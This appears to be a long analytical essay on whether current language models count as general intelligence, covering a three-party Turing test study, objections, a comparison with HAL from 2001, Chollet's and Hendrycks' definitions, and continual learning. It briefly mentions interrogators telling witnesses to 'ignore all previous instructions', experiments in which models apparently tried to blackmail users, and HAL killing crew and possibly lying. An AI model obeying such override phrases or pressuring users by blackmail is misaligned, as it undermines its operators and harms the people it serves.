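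The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked this step on Daily Nous. In principle, he wrote, an enormous look-up table could hold a suitable answer to anything someone might type without being at all intelligent. He also thinks a good inference has to use everything we know, including how the system came about. You can recognise fruit at a glance, but you should stop trusting the glance once you learn that many people have been making imitation fruit. LLMs did not grow up or go to school, he says, unlike HAL, whose schooling the film mentions.

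The look-up table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. It does less damage to the argument that intelligence is the best explanation for those answers, because that argument only requires intelligence to explain them better than the alternatives do. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so it can't explain anything an actual LLM does. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter, because if one unintelligent system could give the right answers, smaller ones might too. He may be right, but the only examples he offers are LLMs, which he assumes are unintelligent. His remark about fruit is more persuasive. Knowing that a model was trained on most of the internet should lower our confidence that a clever answer required intelligence, and the remedy is to give it problems that nobody had written about.

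### What the Turing test study measured

The best-known evidence for the lowest level comes from a study in which people took a machine for the human more often than they took the human for one. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published the full version in May, though the first results had been public for more than a year and Johnson mentions them in support of the comment. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the comment, although both work in San Diego.)

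In each game an interrogator typed messages to two witnesses, a person and a machine, side by side on a split screen. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were the human, and after five minutes the interrogator had to choose which one was. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as witness, which gave 1,023 usable games. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators were paying attention.

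Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it had a "persona prompt", instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. LLaMa with the same instructions won 56%. A result of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the model from the human, so they found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the humans. Without the persona, both models had only the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and some background, such as recent news. GPT-4.5 then won 36% and LLaMa 38%. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only without the persona, won 21%, slightly less than ELIZA's 23%.

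One might object that the persona was a trick by which the researchers won the game for the machine. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into the weights. They still grant that the difference matters. In an interview for UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out how to do so. A person who knew she had to seem young and cool would presumably think to use the slang without being told.

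Turing forecast that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. A machine that won 30% of its games would meet that forecast. GPT-4.5 narrowly met it overall even without the persona, but won only 28% among the undergraduates. ELIZA, which has almost no understanding, won 27% among the Prolific workers, so a result near Turing's figure is weak evidence of intelligence. The 73% that GPT-4.5 won with the persona is much stronger evidence, because interrogators who were guessing would have produced 50%.

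Five minutes is also short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games that nobody could end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56% again and ELIZA fell to 17%, which suggests that the extra time helped people spot the old chatbot but not the LLMs. Participants who said they knew a lot about LLMs were no better at spotting them, but the researchers did not specifically recruit AI experts, so how well specialists would do remains unknown.

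Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games in the original studies, and asked the kind of questions about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined in only 12%. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human, so to win, a machine had to hide how much it knew. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, and that people no longer regard knowledge as a sign of being human.

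This is enough for the lowest level of evidence, which requires adequate conversation. It is weaker evidence that AI has matched the machines of fiction, few of which pretend to be human. HAL's crew knows it is a computer, so it has no need to use slang or feign ignorance of orbital mechanics.

### Results since February, and a sceptical survey

The evidence at the higher levels has become stronger since the comment appeared. In February a reader of Leiter Reports asked whether LLMs that solve new mathematical problems use new ideas or apply known techniques to similar cases. Another reader cited a day-old paper on AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and said the answer was somewhere in between but closer to known techniques. In November, Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof is correct, it belongs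 at the superhuman level, although a mathematician shares the credit and we can't tell from the announcement alone how much each contributed.

Another doubt is whether the models can cope with anything unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by having the player work out the rules of new games through trial and error, and GPT-6 Astra scored above 60% even with the less helpful harness. Chen and colleagues claimed only that AI had reached the expert level, so their case does not depend on results like these. But anyone who rejected the claim in February because the models had never discovered anything or mastered anything new now needs a different reason.

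AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, includes a survey of researchers that seems to be evidence against this view. TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 respondents thought adding more computing power and data to current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. According to The Decoder, two thirds of the respondents worked in universities and just over half were in North America.

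The survey is weaker evidence against the comment than the percentage suggests. It closed before any of the 2026 models existed, and it asked where scaling would lead, not whether existing systems were generally intelligent by the standard of an ordinary person. Developers have changed their methods as well as adding hardware, so a respondent could now think Astra is AGI and still say he was right about scaling. According to The Decoder, the report listed the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for events among the weaknesses of current systems. If the 76% had those weaknesses in mind, they may have had a higher threshold for AGI than Chen and colleagues, and both could be right.

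### Replies to the objections

Chen and colleagues spend much of their comment on objections. The most familiar is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. In Johnson's version, such a system must fail on truly new problems. A reader of Leiter Reports thought the comment dismissed this objection too quickly and offered a milder one. He wrote that LLMs can only fill in gaps between things they have seen, but that most of what people do, including in science, is filling in gaps too. Another reader replied that there are so many possible inputs that almost anything new goes beyond the training data, and that models can pick up new patterns from their context windows in ways that gap-filling hardly explains.

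Some critics say that LLMs have no model of the world. In a passage of their comment quoted by a reader of Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A current model will give a sensible answer to the question of what would have happened if the coffee had spilled on the keyboard instead of the tray. The same reader objected that the philosopher John Searle had long ago described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. The requirement is low enough that the man and his book would meet it, and Chen and colleagues would probably consider that correct.

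A related complaint is that LLMs understand only words. One reader of Leiter Reports cited a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who had asked models to draw a possum with some body parts labelled. They drew a decent possum, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. The reader blamed the models' lack of experience of animals outside text. Another reader blamed engineering, because companies had added vision to language models after the fact. He expected the models to pass the test within three years. I find the second explanation more plausible, since a child who knew possums only from books would still put the ear on the head.

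Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence requires a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his mind. Turing had made a similar argument using Helen Keller as his example. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then called it biased to include moving around. He has a point about the definition. Their argument also doesn't help show that the machines of science fiction have arrived, because Data and the T-800 have bodies and use them constantly.

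LLMs also state falsehoods with confidence, or "hallucinate." The comment answers that humans have false memories and cognitive biases, and assert those confidently too. Readers of Daily Nous found the comparison too easy. One noted that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers to distrust, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. That is a serious defect in a colleague, but HAL may share it. HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail, the astronauts find nothing wrong with it, and HAL blames human error. The film doesn't settle whether HAL's report was a mistake or a lie.

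Chen and colleagues also complain that industry leaders base their standards on what would be profitable. Johnson gives perfect reliability, revolutionary discoveries and instant learning as examples of demands we don't make of individual people. I agree about the first two, but the third depends on how much learning the critic demands. Nobody learns a new job instantly, though an employer does expect an ordinary person hired in January to know more about the work by March.

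### Inefficient learning and the missing self

Children learn a concept from a few examples, while LLMs need enormous amounts of text. Researchers call this low sample efficiency, and LeCun made the same complaint when he compared teenage drivers with self-driving cars. Chen and colleagues reply that a slow learner can still end up equally able. A chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who reached it in a year.

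This answers the objection they state. If the question is how good somebody is at chess, it doesn't matter how long she took to learn. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that a baby and an LLM are too different for the comparison, and suggested that the baby recognises patterns whereas the LLM relies on sheer quantity. This may be so, but even a large difference of this kind is still only a difference in how they learned.

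The chess example leaves out new tasks, though. If you needed one of the two masters to learn bridge and play for your club by the summer, you would choose the one who learned chess in a year, because she is better at learning new tasks. General intelligence is supposed to include coping with new tasks, so sample efficiency must be at least partly relevant to it.

An advocate of the comment could answer that LLMs are slow only in training. Inside the context window they learn quickly, sometimes from two or three examples, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig stressed in 2023. An LLM might therefore pick up the rules of bridge sooner than either master. This is the best available answer, but it changes the kind of learning under discussion. Both masters keep what they learn, while a model with frozen weights can follow a game you explain to it but needs the explanation again in each new context.

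The comment also addresses the objection that LLMs lack a sense of self. Continuity is the part of this objection that matters for learning on the fly, since by default LLMs carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. David Duffy, a reader of Daily Nous, compared LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who may not remember a conversation from an hour ago. He doesn't think such a condition stops someone from being generally intelligent.

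The strongest argument in these discussions for the general intelligence of machines without lasting memory is a comparison with amnesia, and it seems correct. A patient with severe amnesia may talk well, play cards and solve a crossword, and we wouldn't say he had lost his general intelligence along with his memory. A critic who makes lasting memory a condition of general intelligence has to explain why that condition applies to the machine and not to the patient.

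The comparison has two limits. First, even people with profound amnesia usually still learn in some ways. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new memories after brain surgery in 1953, got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although each day he thought he was doing it for the first time. A frozen model doesn't improve even in that way. Second, nobody would put Molaison in charge of a spacecraft, so although his case supports the claim that current systems are intelligent, it counts against the idea that they could replace HAL.

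Another reader of Leiter Reports doubted that there was any single entity to call intelligent. He saw no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between his conversation with a model and somebody else's an hour earlier, and thought that companies had drawn these lines for marketing. Somebody replied that he had been assuming that LLMs exist. The worry has some basis, because nobody could be sure which of the fifty copies of the house-style assistant had learned what. But it hardly affects whether the system answering your question does so intelligently. It affects the comparison with fiction more, since HAL is one computer with one memory, and the astronauts know they are always talking to the same HAL.

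### HAL, ability by ability

The claim that current models have a broader range of abilities than HAL is easy to check against the film, at least roughly. David Stork, chief scientist at a California research centre owned by the electronics company Ricoh, did an earlier version of this check in the 1990s. For his book *HAL's Legacy*, he asked specialists to compare HAL with the real computer science of the day. The book includes chapters on HAL's chess, speech and reliability, and an interview with Minsky, who had advised the film-makers. *Review of HAL's Legacy* (Hubbard, 1997) singled out HAL's ability to speak and understand English as more important than its chess.

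Overall, Stork told Wurth in *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, the film-makers had been optimistic, or the field had turned out to be much harder. They had also missed some trends. In a 2001 talk, Stork noted that the film has no laptops and that HAL is as large as a school bus, whereas real computers had become small. HAL's size looks like a better guess now, given how much hardware Astra's training took.

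| Ability | HAL in the film | Machines by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beats an astronaut in a casual game | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but could do nothing else |
| Conversation | Chats with the crew and gives a television interview | People took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of the fifteen-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, though in typed messages |
| Speech | Understands the crew and answers aloud | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig already listed transcribing speech among the models' tasks in 2023, and chatbots can talk |
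| Lip-reading | Follows a private conversation through a window | A specialised program outdid a professional lip-reader on television clips in 2016 |
| Reading faces | Recognises a crew member in a sketch and notices that another is upset | Models can describe faces in pictures, but a face is an unreliable guide to what somebody feels |
| Planning | Works out how to get rid of the crew | Coding agents draft features and fix bugs by themselves once a user has set the task |
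| Running a ship unattended | Looks after the ship and three hibernating astronauts, until it decides to kill them | Ordinary software steers uncrewed probes; LLM agents typically wait for somebody to give them a task |

Machines have matched or surpassed HAL on most rows, but different machines did so on different rows, and HAL is a single system. Deep Blue can't read lips, and the lip-reading program can't hold a conversation. An LLM with the right harness could use both programs, and this objection largely disappears if we count the whole arrangement as one system, as we presumably do with HAL.

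Current models also have abilities that aren't in the table, such as writing computer programs, translating between dozens of languages and doing olympiad mathematics. HAL does none of these in the film, but the comparison is a little unfair because the film shows only what the story needs. A computer that can run a mission to Jupiter could probably do some mathematics if asked. The claim is true of the abilities HAL displays on screen, but a fair-minded viewer would still hesitate to say that AI had overtaken HAL, mainly because of the table's last row.

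### Machines that act without being asked

Chen and colleagues accept that present LLMs don't form their own goals or act unprompted. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they say even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. But they hold that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately whenever asked and otherwise does nothing, would be intelligent. Autonomy matters for moral responsibility, they say, which is a different subject from intelligence.

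Will Conner thought this much too quick. He suggested on Daily Nous that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively, a view he noted some experts hold. Another reader asked about experiments in which models had apparently tried to blackmail their users. Someone replied that he knew of none, but there have been some, including the ones Bengio described to Stone. The models in those experiments pursued an aim that looked like their own, but somebody else had set up the situation, so the experiments don't show that a model would start anything if left alone.

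I think an oracle that could answer every question put to it, including questions about what to do next, would be intelligent even if it did nothing between questions. But few stories are about such oracles. The ship's computer in *Star Trek* comes closest, since it mostly waits for an officer to speak. HAL, Data, the T-800 and Samantha act for days or years without anyone telling them what to do next. A system could therefore be generally intelligent in the sense Chen and colleagues intend, match the ship's computer, and still fall well short of Data.

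*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the comment, objects to the comment's shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that brings to mind C-3PO and Commander Data. The term can easily lead a reader who accepts the modest claim about breadth to think he has also accepted that AI has reached Data's level.

*AGI is Here*, a blog post of February 2026, argues that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI count as "minimum viable AGI". Its author judged that they did enough of what he would have expected of AGI in 2018: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and having the flexibility to attempt most tasks that a person can. He granted that people usually mean something more by the word, including robot bodies and a full solution to continuous learning, and that his claim could disappoint those waiting for AGI. He gave few examples, and a reader objected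 that the models were much weaker outside programming, which was the author's own work.

He also thought that some of the missing abilities were due more to the harness than to the model. His example was making a peanut butter sandwich, but the idea applies to autonomy too. An engineer could turn an oracle into something like HAL without changing the model, by connecting it to the ship's instruments and writing a short program that asks it once a minute what the ship should do and then carries out the answer. On this view, autonomy is easy to add, and the comment was right to leave it out of the definition.

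The hard part is deciding what the program should include in the question. By the third month, the right answer may depend on a valve that stuck in the first week, on which of the two astronauts tends to overstate problems, and on a way of docking the pod that has worked better than the one in the manual. HAL would know these things, but the oracle could use them only if somebody, or the oracle itself, had written them down and the program had put the right page into its context window. One reader of *AGI is Here* estimated that the longest task a model could then complete without help would take a person about twelve hours, and suspected that running out of context was one of the main reasons for that limit. Another thought that notepads and skill files already amounted to a weak form of continual learning. If that reader is right, the oracle might be able to get the ship to Jupiter with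 a good enough logbook.

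## The case that a general intelligence must keep learning

Critics could object to the oracle and its logbook in two ways. Some would say the oracle isn't generally intelligent, because general intelligence consists in acquiring new skills and the oracle has only the skills it had at launch. Others wouldn't mind what it was called but would expect it to run the ship badly, because a system that never gets better at its work can't do most jobs. The first objection is about the meaning of "general" and the second is about what employers can use, so evidence about jobs can't refute the first and a definition can't settle the second.

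People often make both claims at once. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman called it a significant step towards AGI but said it was "missing something quite important", and mentioned that it could not keep learning after launch. *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), an article about the release, took him to mean that such systems were not yet autonomous enough to hold a full-time job. The two claims are nearly the same under OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work, but they differ under most other definitions.

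### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

François Chollet, then at Google, made the most careful version of the definitional claim in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He began with two old ideas of what AI is for. In 1968 Minsky called AI the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy, in another researcher's paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen and nobody had prepared them for. Unlike Minsky, who was interested in the skills a machine has, McCarthy was interested in whether it can gain new ones. Chen and colleagues, who judge AI by the breadth and depth of what it can do, are closer to Minsky.

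Chollet objects to counting skills because a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can make a system as good as he likes at any task he knows about in advance. The system may still be helpless at everything else. This objection underlies the point that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig later made about exams. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, whereas the engineers who built Deep Blue did most of its learning for it. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

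He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and adjusts for what the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and spend the same time practising the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the ratio of the speed at which a learner acquires skills to the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. By this ratio, the chess master who took one year to reach her level is more intelligent than the one who took ten, all else being equal, although Chen and colleagues said the difference didn't matter.

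The adjustment for how far the test differs from the practice prevents a system from earning credit by memorising. Chollet measures the difference with algorithmic complexity. The complexity of something, written H, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. He takes the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice material and asks how much more information it would take to turn that into a program that does well enough on the test:

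difficulty = H(test solution, given the practice solution) / H(test solution)

If the test solution is 1,000 bits long, and 200 bits are enough to produce it from the practice solution, the difficulty is 0.2. If the practice solution already passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and passing shows nothing about the system's intelligence. Nobody can calculate H exactly in most cases, so this measure is more of an ideal than a method people can apply. For practical use, Chollet designed a set of small puzzles on coloured grids that require only knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish. ARC-AGI-3 descends from that set.

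Chollet's formal scheme distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is the algorithm that builds and trains a neural network to play a game, and the skill program is the finished network that plays it. By analogy, an LLM with frozen weights is a skill program, and the procedure that trained it is the intelligent system. This distinction clearly supports the view that a system stops being intelligent when its training stops.

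The details of the scheme support that view less well. Chollet calls the separation a conceptual device, and he allows a skill program to have a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task. For simplicity, he also assumes that the intelligent system starts every task from a blank state. He says one could extend the scheme to lifelong learning, but as it stands, a system could score very well while forgetting each task as soon as it finished. Chollet therefore gives good support to the claim that general intelligence requires learning quickly, but almost none to the claim that it requires remembering. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly lists continual learning and data efficiency as separate problems. A system could solve either one without the other, since it might learn bridge from two examples and forget it overnight,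 or need a million games to learn it but never forget it.

Chollet also rejects the idea that a system either has or lacks general intelligence. He thinks that, even in people, it comes in degrees and is always relative to a range of tasks. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Human intelligence is therefore broad but specialised, and Chollet thinks it is a mistake to aim for general intelligence in any absolute sense. If he is right, Huang's "AGI has arrived" and a flat denial of it are both badly put, and it is more useful to ask how efficiently Astra learns the sorts of things people care about.

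Chollet says his definition is meant to help researchers measure progress, not to be the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. That seems right, since an elderly judge may take months to learn a new filing system and still decide difficult cases better than any of her colleagues. By Chollet's ratio, she has become less intelligent with age, but most people would say she is as intelligent as ever and only learns more slowly.

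### Ten abilities and one zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) gives learning a smaller role, as one of ten abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Bengio and Marcus. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Most modern intelligence tests follow this theory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

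| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit alone can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
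| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling what is stored without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero under four headings, and GPT-5 under one, long-term memory storage, which covers ordinary tasks. An examiner might ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday, the ending of a novel draft it read the day before, or the household's grocery list. The examiner might also ask it to format a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. The system also has to keep applying a user's preferences and corrections without being reminded, as the editor in the house-style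 example wanted her assistant to do on Tuesday.

Users often get around the problem by putting everything the model might need into a very large context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because it uses the model's good working memory to make up for a long-term memory it doesn't have. They say it is wasteful and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a job requires context built up over days or weeks. They consider looking things up in a database another contortion. As a real solution, they suggest an added module that would keep adjusting the model's weights based on experience.

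The complaint about cost is weak, since an expensive memory is still a memory. The complaint that the trick fails on jobs lasting weeks is much better. But the definition consists of tasks, and a system that does all of them earns full marks. A system with a well-kept notes file could surely produce the grocery list. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that ChatGPT already had a memory feature when GPT-5 came out, and explains why "memory" may be the wrong name for what is missing. So the zero reflects both a measurement of what GPT-5 could do and a judgement about what should count as remembering.

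These scores are also old, since the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it would do better than GPT-5 on reasoning. GPT-5 scored zero on one part of that category, inferring unstated rules from simple feedback. But without a new official total, nobody can use this definition to show how close Astra is to AGI.

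Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, and a co-writer examined what it would take to earn the points GPT-5 was missing. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought that ordinary research and engineering would probably close every gap except continual learning. They thought that gap would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, though not as big as the neural network design on which LLMs are based. If they are right, developers may at some point have a system that scores close to 90 points in total but zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a kind of amnesia and that its high total could mislead people, so developers should publish all ten scores.

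### Whether nine strengths make up for one weakness

How good such a system looks depends on how one combines its scores. Suppose it scores 80 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 9 × 80 / 10 = 72, which puts the system almost three quarters of the way to AGI. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, puts it at 0, because one score is 0.

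Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is too kind. It lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory, whereas general intelligence, in his view, requires adequate ability in every area. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable setting, p:

score(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the separate scores. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls further the weakest ability has more and more influence, until it alone determines the result. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

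On the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, this method lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (Fourati worked from a total one point higher than the current one.) The true geometric mean is 0 for both models, because each has at least one score of zero. Fourati gives GPT-5's as 16 because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to avoid this, and a smaller number would have given a smaller result.

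This weakness matters in practice. If the imaginary system's memory score rises from 0 to 1, its ordinary average goes from 72 to 72.1, but its geometric mean jumps from 0 to about 52. The geometric mean then depends largely on whether the system remembers nothing or next to nothing, a difference no examiner can measure reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give the models' memory score as 0% in their tables and "near 0%" in their discussion.

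Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, which is closer to the model's 24 than to its 58. That is poor evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. People reason with what they can hold in working memory, and they learn by building on what they have retained. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine because the weakest part often limits a whole machine. But an engine without a fuel pump doesn't run at all, whereas GPT-5 wrote essays and solved olympiad problems despite scoring zero for memory storage. The other nine abilities evidently depend on lasting memory much less in an LLM than the comparison implies.

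### Testing the definition on people with amnesia

The case of Henry Molaison, whose mirror-drawing lessons came up earlier, helps in judging these averages. The medical literature called him H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated his epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. His IQ was 112, slightly above the 104 he had scored before the operation.

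Suppose we generously give Molaison full marks for the other nine abilities and nothing for long-term memory storage. His ordinary average is 90, but his geometric mean is 0, the same as that of something with no abilities at all. Zero is an absurd measure of his intelligence, so a definition of general intelligence on which a single zero cancels everything else can't be right. The 90 seems fair, because Molaison was plainly intelligent but lacked a mental ability that nearly every adult has. Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore grant that a system without lasting memory is intelligent but still refuse to call it an AGI, since it doesn't match a well-educated adult.

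Some critics go further. Henning writes in *Continual Learning* that a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week lacks "the most basic substrate of intelligence". Molaison couldn't have remembered either, but he could probably have looked after the plants with a chart on the kitchen wall, and nobody would have concluded that he had no intelligence because he needed it.

A critic can correctly reply that Molaison's intelligence came from the 27 years he spent learning before his operation. But an LLM also did a great deal of learning before its weights were frozen, from far more text than he ever read. If past learning is enough for him, the critic needs another reason why it isn't enough for an LLM.

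A better reply is that Molaison never stopped learning altogether. Park (2026), in *Position*, describes two kinds of memory. Explicit memory holds facts and events, can form after a single experience, and relies on the hippocampus. Implicit memory holds skills and habits, builds up slowly through repetition, and relies on other parts of the brain. Molaison's mirror drawing relied on implicit memory. Park thinks LLM training closely resembles the formation of implicit memory, because training also makes small corrections after each error, over a very large number of examples. If so, freezing a model's weights ends the kind of learning that Molaison kept and that gave the model its abilities.

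Park argues instead that AGI needs something like explicit memory, because long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and awareness of one's own thinking depend on it. He compares an LLM that multiplies 17 by 6 to an abacus, which also produces 102 without understanding numbers. But Molaison could still reason after losing nearly all ability to form new explicit memories, though he could draw on old ones. Park has a stronger case on long-term planning, since a plan that takes weeks is useless to someone who soon forgets making it.

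Molaison had 27 years to learn before he lost his memory, so it is useful to compare him with people who had much less time. Park cites a 1997 study by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues of three young people with damage to the hippocampus dating from birth or childhood. They could not reliably recall what had happened that day, but they went to ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and picked up a roughly normal stock of facts. Their cases are evidence against making memory for events a condition of intelligence. But they became intelligent by learning words and facts and keeping them for years, so their cases also show how much lasting learning a person with amnesia may still do.

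The definitional claim holds only in a narrower form than its supporters usually suggest. A general intelligence has to cope with new tasks, so it must be able to learn while working on them. It need not remember them the next day, since Molaison could not and was still generally intelligent. A critic can still say that a system without lasting learning lacks a normal human ability, and can reserve the term AGI for systems with the full range of those abilities. That is a reasonable way to use the term, but it means that a model can be generally intelligent without being AGI.

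### Why a worker has to improve

Molaison could not hold an ordinary job after his operation, so his case does not count against the practical claim. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, set out that claim in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build LLM tools for his show that would tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips worth posting and help him write essays. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they should suit an LLM, but he rated the models at five out of ten. He was more bothered that they stayed at five. "The reason humans are so useful is not mainly their raw intelligence", he wrote, but that they notice their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

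Patel compared teaching an LLM to teaching a child the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher adds to the notes and calls in another student. Patel thought that no child would learn this way, however good the notes became, and that users had no other way to teach an LLM anything.

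The example is somewhat exaggerated, because every child in it is a beginner, whereas an LLM starts each session having already had an enormous amount of practice. A fairer comparison would be a band that hires a different professional saxophonist every night. Notes saying that the band takes the second number slowly and skips the last repeat would help each new player a lot. But nobody could write down everything the regular saxophonist knew about when the drummer is going to speed up, so the band would probably sound worse without her.

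Patel had seen this difference in his own work. When he wrote an essay with an LLM, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and told it what he thought. After about four paragraphs it started making good suggestions, but at the end of the session it lost everything it had learned about his taste. Summarising a long session so the model could continue didn't fully solve the problem. He would work hard with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to make code faster, but after the next summary it would often undo the change because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to fail more often outside programming, where less of the work exists as text.

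Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years. Patel disagreed. He thought that without further progress, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because an AI that can do many parts of a job still can't replace an employee who knows the firm. Claude could rewrite his transcripts, but he kept paying a person to do it because she would learn what he liked.

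Others in the industry also saw memory as a gap. Khoja and Hiscott report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named it as a key missing capability in August 2025, and that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an interview that autumn that AGI was about a decade away. But Patel's evidence is one man's experience with models that are now more than a year old, and Brockman has since said that notes work much better than people expected. If someone repeated the hundred hours with Astra, the score might well be higher than five.

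Patel's complaint was about a lack of improvement, so a higher score would not necessarily answer it. Suppose that an assistant does a job at seven out of ten and never changes, while a trainee starts at four and gains half a point a month. The trainee catches up after six months and is better from then on. The firm would still want the assistant for work that lasts a week. If the assistant started at ten, the trainee would never overtake it, and the firm would have no reason to care whether the assistant could learn. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers seldom hire people at random and usually look for specialists. A developer can train a model to be a specialist before a firm uses it, so a sufficiently good model might need to learn much less on the job than a person does.

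Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that he thought something other than learning was holding the models back on most useful tasks. At programming, for example, they could not match a person who had three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much. But by February 2026 the estimate from the reader of *AGI is Here* was already twelve hours. Longer jobs depend more on things a model can only find out along the way, so Greenblatt's point has probably weakened since he made it.

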